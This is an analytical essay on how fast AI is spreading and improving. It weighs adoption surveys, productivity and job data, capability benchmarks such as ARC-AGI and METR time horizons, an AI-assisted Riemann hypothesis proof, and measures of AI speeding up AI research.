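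The large effects come at the last stage of this chain, adaptation, so a faster first stage makes little difference if adaptation is the slowest. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but an insurer that wants to use it to handle claims still has to redesign jobs, retrain staff and satisfy its regulator. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) says that adaptation takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

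He also thinks that reliability lags behind capability. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, completes 70% of its tasks. If it succeeds every time on the same 70%, a company could safely give it those tasks. If it fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task, it would be nearly useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

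Institutions can take much longer to change than individual users. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. In some fields, competition also cancels out the gains from new technology. If AI makes it easier to file lawsuits, lawyers on both sides have more to do, and their clients may be no better off.

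Narayanan adds in the essay's slides that slow adoption can hold back AI's capabilities. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. This premise conflicts most directly with the idea of a software intelligence explosion, which would not depend on customers adopting AI.

### Electric factories

The standard precedent is the electrification of factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used it to explain why years of computer purchases by companies had barely raised productivity. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, and central power stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Yet in 1900, according to David's figures in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the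 mechanical power in factories. The factory share took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

Factory design contributed a good deal to the delay. According to the History News Network, one huge engine in a steam-powered factory drove a whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the work on several floors around the engine. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced steam with electric power but kept the rest of the factory as it was, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and arranged the floor to suit the flow of work. Narayanan says this took 40 years and also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the sharp rise in American manufacturing productivity after the First World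 War to this new kind of factory.

Steam was also slow to produce gains, which came only after 1830, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (cited in IMF, 2025). Industries that used steam were at first such a small part of the economy that even rapid growth in them could not raise overall growth much. AI's effect is limited in the same way as long as programmers and a few other professions do most of the serious work with it.

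These cases show that an obviously useful technology can take decades to produce its benefits, but they are weaker evidence of how many decades AI will need. Electricity took so long partly because people had to build power stations, string wires and replace factories that still worked, whereas AI reaches firms through computers and connections they already have. The guide accepts that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but argues that habits and organisations change as slowly as ever. Current data can partly test that claim.

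### How many firms use AI

The best regular figures for the United States come from the Census Bureau, which surveys a sample of 1.2 million businesses and receives about 20,000 responses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that the new wording alone raised the figure for manufacturing by 159%. Combining the two series would therefore show a false surge in adoption.

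On the new question, about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for early May, and figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis put the share at about 22% by July. The share rose steadily, about as firms had expected. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, firms' answers around the turn of the year implied that 22% would be using AI within six months.

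At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031, less than a decade after ChatGPT appeared. Electricity spread more slowly, driving less than 5% of factory machinery two decades after the light bulb. But a firm counts as an AI user if anyone there used AI for any business purpose in the past two weeks, which is a far smaller change than replacing a steam engine.

It is easy to read too much into short stretches of the series. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". That figure came from the old question and weighted firms by their number of employees. Adoption has risen since, but the question's wording has changed, so the figures can't be compared exactly.

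Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | December 2025 | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
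| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% |

Allen thinks firm size explains most of the spread. Firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. But firm size cannot explain all of it, because weighting the Census figures by employment raises them only from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to 78%. The wording of the questions and the choice of respondents must explain much of the rest. Executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in a Census form, and they may feel some pressure to say that it uses AI.

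Most use of AI is shallow. In the Real-Time Population Survey, only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of small businesses used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The gap between those two figures is more informative than the 86% itself, which is not a reliable guide to small businesses in general because all 2,473 respondents had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme.

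### Productivity and profits

If AI had already produced large gains, executives should have noticed them. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that report any effect on profits has stayed at 37%. Executives gave these answers to a firm that sells advice on AI, so the flat profit figure is more believable than the rising one.

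A larger survey found even less effect. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), researchers for the US National Bureau of Economic Research questioned executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% reported that it had not affected their productivity in the past three years, and over 90% reported no effect on employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, though 60% still expected no effect. Few of them had much personal experience with AI, since they used it for an average of about an hour and a half a week and 28% never used it.

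Low use largely explains the small gains. The slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If people got 25% more done in those hours, labour productivity across the economy would rise by 0.125 to 0.875%. The lower figure would be very hard to detect in national statistics.

### Writing code and shipping software

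Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else and face few regulatory barriers, so large effects should appear early in their work. In research that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites the same 30% from a paper on 100,000 developers, which also found an eightfold increase in lines of code.

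They explain the gap by dividing an engineer's work into three parts: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that somebody has checked and will answer for. AI has greatly sped up the second part, which Narayanan estimates is about a third of the work. If AI made that part instantaneous and everything else took as long as before, the same engineers could produce 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as much. A 30% increase is well below that 50% limit.

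The ceiling is uncertain. Studies from before the arrival of coding agents found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, which would put the maximum gain between 10% and 156%. Releases are also a crude measure, because a release may contain anything from one small fix to a year's work. The calculation also assumes that AI never helps with deciding or delivering, but people disagree about whether it will.

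### Jobs and young workers

Layoff announcements are poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor examined several layoffs that executives attributed to AI and found that each company was under financial pressure. Block, a payments company that cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic. They also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI but only 2% had made them because of AI they were using. New York State now asks employers who announce mass layoffs whether AI contributed. By late May 2026, only one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may have reasons not to report that AI contributed.

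Narayanan and Kapoor point out that layoffs are also a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, because firms that need fewer people tend to hire less instead. Federal Reserve economists found that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Their method doesn't count the self-employed, so some of the slowdown may come from engineers starting businesses. Slower hiring would hurt people looking for a first job more than those who already have one.

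The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found this pattern in an August 2026 update to their Stanford research on young workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below their peers', although there was no widespread displacement of workers overall. The rival explanation is that many exposed jobs are in software and related industries, which hired far too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Companies cutting costs often stop recruiting juniors first, whether or not they use AI.

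If the gap is an aftereffect of the pandemic, it should fade, and it should be smallest in AI-exposed jobs outside the technology industry, such as customer service. If it keeps widening in those jobs, AI becomes the better explanation. Even then, a 19% shortfall in one age group would fit the normal-technology view, which holds that AI will change jobs a great deal over time. But the slow change in the averages would be less reassuring, because a change that is gradual across the economy can still be abrupt for recent graduates.

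### Consumers and revenue

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often point to a chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months. The guide points out that the chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. ChatGPT's growth also slowed once curious people had tried it, and a year later it had about 200 million users. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

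That last figure may depend more on the design of the menu than on people's habits, because OpenAI could raise it immediately by selecting those models automatically. Consumer use has also kept growing, and by November 2025 about half of Americans used generative AI outside work, ten percentage points more than a year earlier.

Revenue is stronger evidence of adoption than trial use, since it comes from customers who pay every month. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue equals less than 0.5% of US GDP. If it tripled twice more, it would equal about 4%, and the effects would no longer be hard to find.

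This growth and the slow Census figures can both be right, because the Census counts a firm that spends millions of dollars on coding agents the same as one whose owner asked a chatbot to draft an advertisement. AI may be spreading slowly across firms while a minority use it more and more intensively. Allen notes that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI. However, revenue does not measure what customers gain from AI, and the survey answers on profits suggest that many are still paying mostly in the hope of future gains.

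### AI that could do whole jobs

Critics of the normal-technology view mostly accept that past technologies spread slowly, but they doubt that AI will continue to resemble them. An electric motor still needed a worker to run the machine, and the factory had to be rearranged around both. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and asks what they would move to if machines replaced brains as well. A system that could decide, execute and deliver would not have to fit into anyone's existing routine. Much of the slow work of adaptation is dividing tasks between people and machines, and such a system would leave far less of that work to do.

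The political scientist Yascha Mounk raised a version of this objection with Narayanan in a 2026 interview. He said established companies may be slow to reorganise, but new ones could build themselves around AI from the start, with agents that judge which problems are worth solving and test the results. Such companies would not need to persuade an old firm to change if they could take its customers. The objection is serious because competition can spread a way of working much faster than persuasion does.

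The first of Narayanan's two replies is that many obstacles lie outside any company. Clinical trials of a new drug can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and regulation often forbids productive uses of AI. This is convincing for medicine, but much less so for software, advertising or bookkeeping, where a new company can start selling in weeks.

The second reply is that people can insist on human accountability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if the technical barriers disappear, law and shared norms can keep engineers responsible for what they deliver, much as a crane operator is responsible for the load the crane lifts. But accountability of this kind is a policy, so it supports a forecast of slow change only if governments and customers enforce it against companies that could save money by ignoring it.

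Predictions that AI would take over whole jobs have a poor record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI eagerly, and there are more of them than before. In May 2026, Thompson quoted François Chollet's remark that AI still could not do any job from 2022 end to end. This is good evidence that AI can do part of a job without eliminating it, but it doesn't cover AI that can do a whole job.

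Chess shows how the relationship between people and computers can change. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person and a computer playing together could beat the strongest computer alone. Eventually the programs became so good that the person had nothing to add. Narayanan replies in his slides that most tasks aren't like chess, where computing speed is decisive, and he may be right. Still, a survey of chess teams in 2000 would have shown people and machines working together very well, but would not have shown how long this would last.

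Narayanan now states the limits of his view more openly. In 2025, the guide left its concession about recursive self-improvement to a footnote. In the 2026 keynote, he says the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and names recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He does not expect it to put everyone out of work, because he thinks it would mainly improve things that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and leave the outside obstacles in place. He needs these additional arguments because the history of electricity doesn't show what self-improving AI would do.

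Adoption statistics have the same limitation, since they describe systems that firms have already deployed. They also fit two explanations for the small gains so far. Firms may be slow to reorganise, in which case a better model will not help them much. Or current AI may be too unreliable to use unsupervised, in which case a sufficiently reliable model could speed up adoption abruptly. Narayanan believes some of each, and his finding about reliability supports the second. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow firms through a large improvement in reliability and see whether those that had held back adopted AI within months or still needed years.

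## What tests of AI capability show

Capability tests, unlike adoption statistics, measure the newest models directly, so they are most relevant to one form of the tool view, the claim that AGI is distant because today's systems lack something essential. Several sceptics described what was missing precisely enough for others to test it.

### Doubts in testable form

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He concluded that a language model would never learn this, not even a "GPT-5000". ChatGPT came out that November, and its successors easily answered questions about this kind of everyday physics.

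LeCun also argued that errors accumulate because a language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, a 500-piece answer would have less than a 1% chance of being right. The formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Models trained to reason at length before answering often correct their mistakes, and they now get long programs and proofs right.

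The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees reliability as the main problem. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he says that succeeding half the time on software tasks is a low bar and does not show that a model can do other things, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. He credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, rather than to larger language models.

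François Chollet built a test to find out whether language models could solve problems unlike any in their training data. He thought that the models mostly recalled and recombined patterns from that data, so they would fail on such problems however large they grew.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet published the first version of ARC in 2019, along with a definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. On that definition, a high score at chess or law exams is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough training data can train a system to do well at either. Each ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and most people find them easy.

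The third version replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, discover the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how many actions that takes compared with a human player. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has verified these scores:

| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
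| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Single digits at launch | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, got two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that let it use OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The lower score is the fair comparison with other models, but the higher one is a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, because a customer can use the whole system.

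ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Chollet had given the reason in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version. In his view, solving the puzzles does not make a system general, and AGI will have arrived only when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He stated that criterion in advance, so applying it now is not moving the goalposts, though it may look that way because AI systems beat each version faster than the one before. A small game with a definite end is also still very different from most of the work people do.

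His prediction about plain language models held up better than his doubts about what would follow them. Making the models larger did little to raise their scores on ARC. Within a few years, companies supplied much of what was missing by training models through trial and error to reason at length, and scores rose.

### Mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original problems whose answers a computer can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research, and its problems can take a specialist weeks. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026, after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on these in September and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, and that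 Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the faulty problems in the original set cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a perfect solver would have scored 58%. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems.

That reservation does not apply to a problem that nobody had solved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with an internal version of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes where the zeta function equals zero, and this governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that the work took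 about six weeks.

Alpöge published a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The remaining risk is that the theorem in the code differs from the one mathematicians mean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library, used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis. They then checked the proof with separate programs. On 21 November they certified both the match and the proof, but only for the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims a more general one.

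Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check on his own computer, according to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and published the day after the company's shares began trading, but anyone with a computer can repeat the check without trusting him. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #196*.

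The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was delighted but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand himself, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). (Conrad once supervised Alessandro Masullo, who released his own incomplete proof on the same day, after almost 12 years of work without AI.)

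This makes it hard to maintain that language models can only repeat what people already know. If recombining known ideas was enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, recombination is not much of a limit. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), even Anthropic said in August that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

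The result is less conclusive about AI working alone because Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach. Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, and he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore better evidence that AI can carry out a research programme than that it can choose one.

### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a task takes a person. This is more practical than a percentage on a mathematics test, which does not show how much of a person's work a model could take over.

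METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Skilled contractors attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. A model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

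*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

Success rates decline gradually as tasks get longer, so the measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, but this estimate shows why Marcus objects to the 50% threshold.

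LeCun's formula would predict a smaller gap. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's was less than a tenth, which suggests that some tasks were much harder for it than others of the same length. METR saw this directly in GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. By Narayanan's reasoning about reliability, consistent failures matter less than inconsistent ones.

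The 50% horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts it at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and few were left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

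The human times are uncertain too. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that allowing for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, while a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. The trend would still be wrong if METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, and the available data could not rule that out.

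### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. It concluded that models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that this progress was becoming more difficult to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

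This is near the top of what one well-informed forecaster thought likely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, writes that in January she predicted the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she considered that forecast much too conservative.

The models did far worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

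Training on answers that a computer can check probably explains much of the contrast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, but warned that it might have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### What the tests leave out

Some test items are flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems from real projects. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. An old score may therefore be too low because of faulty checks or too high because of leaked problems.

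Even when the test questions are sound, the tasks are more clearly defined than most work. METR's contractors and models start with full instructions and no history, like a new freelancer, whereas an employee knows the project and has to work out what colleagues want. A program can also pass its automatic checks but be too badly written to use. METR has found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

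OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work give a more realistic picture. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on such work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that benchmark trends would imply horizons more than 30 times as long. He corrected the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Part of the gap exists because the people who do this work know it well and finish faster than METR's contractors would.

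Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though two of them lead Epoch's general index of capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

These tests include almost no physical work. METR did include driving in its 2025 comparison of fields, and estimated that Tesla's software was improving by less than one doubling a year. That is far slower than in programming, and it gives some support to LeCun's view that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world.

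### The trial of experienced developers

A randomised trial can show whether AI helps with real work. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software and collected 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

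The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. They knew their code very well, kept high standards and accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so checking and correcting took up much of their time. The trial involved few people and one kind of work, but it gives strong reason not to rely on users' own estimates of their productivity.

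METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part before finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. By then the slowdown reported in 2025 no longer described current tools well, though METR could not say how much they had improved.

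### Which claims of distance survive

Some of the best-known technical arguments for the tool view no longer hold, because systems built on language models can solve unfamiliar puzzles, reason through many steps and help prove new theorems. Marcus can fairly reply that the Riemann proof depended on Lean, a symbolic tool of the kind he has long recommended. That supports his theory of how to build AI, but it gives little support to the forecast that AGI is decades away, since engineers can already add such tools to their systems. The tool view's claims about reliability, judgement, workplace knowledge and physical skill have held up much better.

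Progress on mental work that can be checked automatically is encouraging for Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029. The weak results on judgement are a bigger obstacle, because his test requires a machine to match people across human thinking, including the parts that can't be checked this way.

Believers in an early superintelligence can point to horizons that double every few months. But Naam notes that the original *AI 2027* scenario had models completing tasks of several months by now, compared with about a week in METR's update. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year in about 20 more months. The scenario also requires AI that can decide which research is worth doing, but METR's staff found none of the models' ideas for new tests useful.

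## How far AI already speeds up AI research

AI can save researchers time even if it cannot choose good research questions. Recursive self-improvement may start as ordinary help, with AI writing code and running experiments for the people who build the next model. The superintelligence view is right only if that help grows until AI improves itself faster and faster. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research AI does, and in autumn 2026 METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records.

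### Code and research led by Claude

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its working software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure excludes drafts that nobody used, but it does not show who decided what the code should do or how much the company needed it.

The article also cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the test. Researchers need this skill, but reproducing a known result is much easier than finding a new one.

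The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process leaves the whole process limited by the next slowest step.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the index depends on how well Claude can judge who led a piece of work.

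Claude's share of the work is also different from how much it speeds research up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the rest of the work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter, which is doubtful if the rest requires most of the judgement.

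### Agents that need help

OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

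How much time such an agent saves depends on how much help it needs. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task, OpenAI saves most of a working day, but if she spends five hours, she might as well have done the task herself. The success rate does not measure how long she spends helping.

In September, Naam concluded that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat and showed no sign of an intelligence explosion. The agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, which counts against his conclusion. But the 16-minute horizon he calculated still helps explain why people have to watch the agents so closely.

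In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on their own on research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

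Two projects are a small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. The judges may also have been harsh, since they had already answered the same questions their own way. But the result agrees with what researchers at Anthropic told METR's staff, which is that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarising METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

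### From more code to better models

Code output, research output and AI capability are different measures, and a large gain in code can lead to only a small gain in capability. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's total output. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and warned that others at METR disagreed with him.

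A simple model shows how eightfold can become twofold. Let *C* be the amount of useful code and *W* all the other work that research requires, and suppose that research output is

*Q* = *C*^*a* × *W*^(1−*a*),

where *a* is the weight of coding in research. If *W* stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^*a*. This is 2 if *a* is one third, but only about 1.5 if *a* is one fifth. If AI writes twice as many lines as necessary, so that useful code has risen only fourfold, even a weight of one third gives 1.6.

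Faster researchers do not speed up model improvement by the same factor either. In the growth model, with λ at 0.5, doubling research labour makes software improve about 1.4 times as fast. If software accounts for half of capability progress and steadily growing computing power for the other half, overall progress becomes only 1.2 times as fast. To double the pace of overall progress under these assumptions, software would have to improve three times as fast, which would take nine times as much research labour.

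METR had similar reasons to expect no large change. In its report, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably to produce a clear acceleration.

In a METR (2026) survey on AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. The gap makes sense because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. When asked the same question about value for different dates, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

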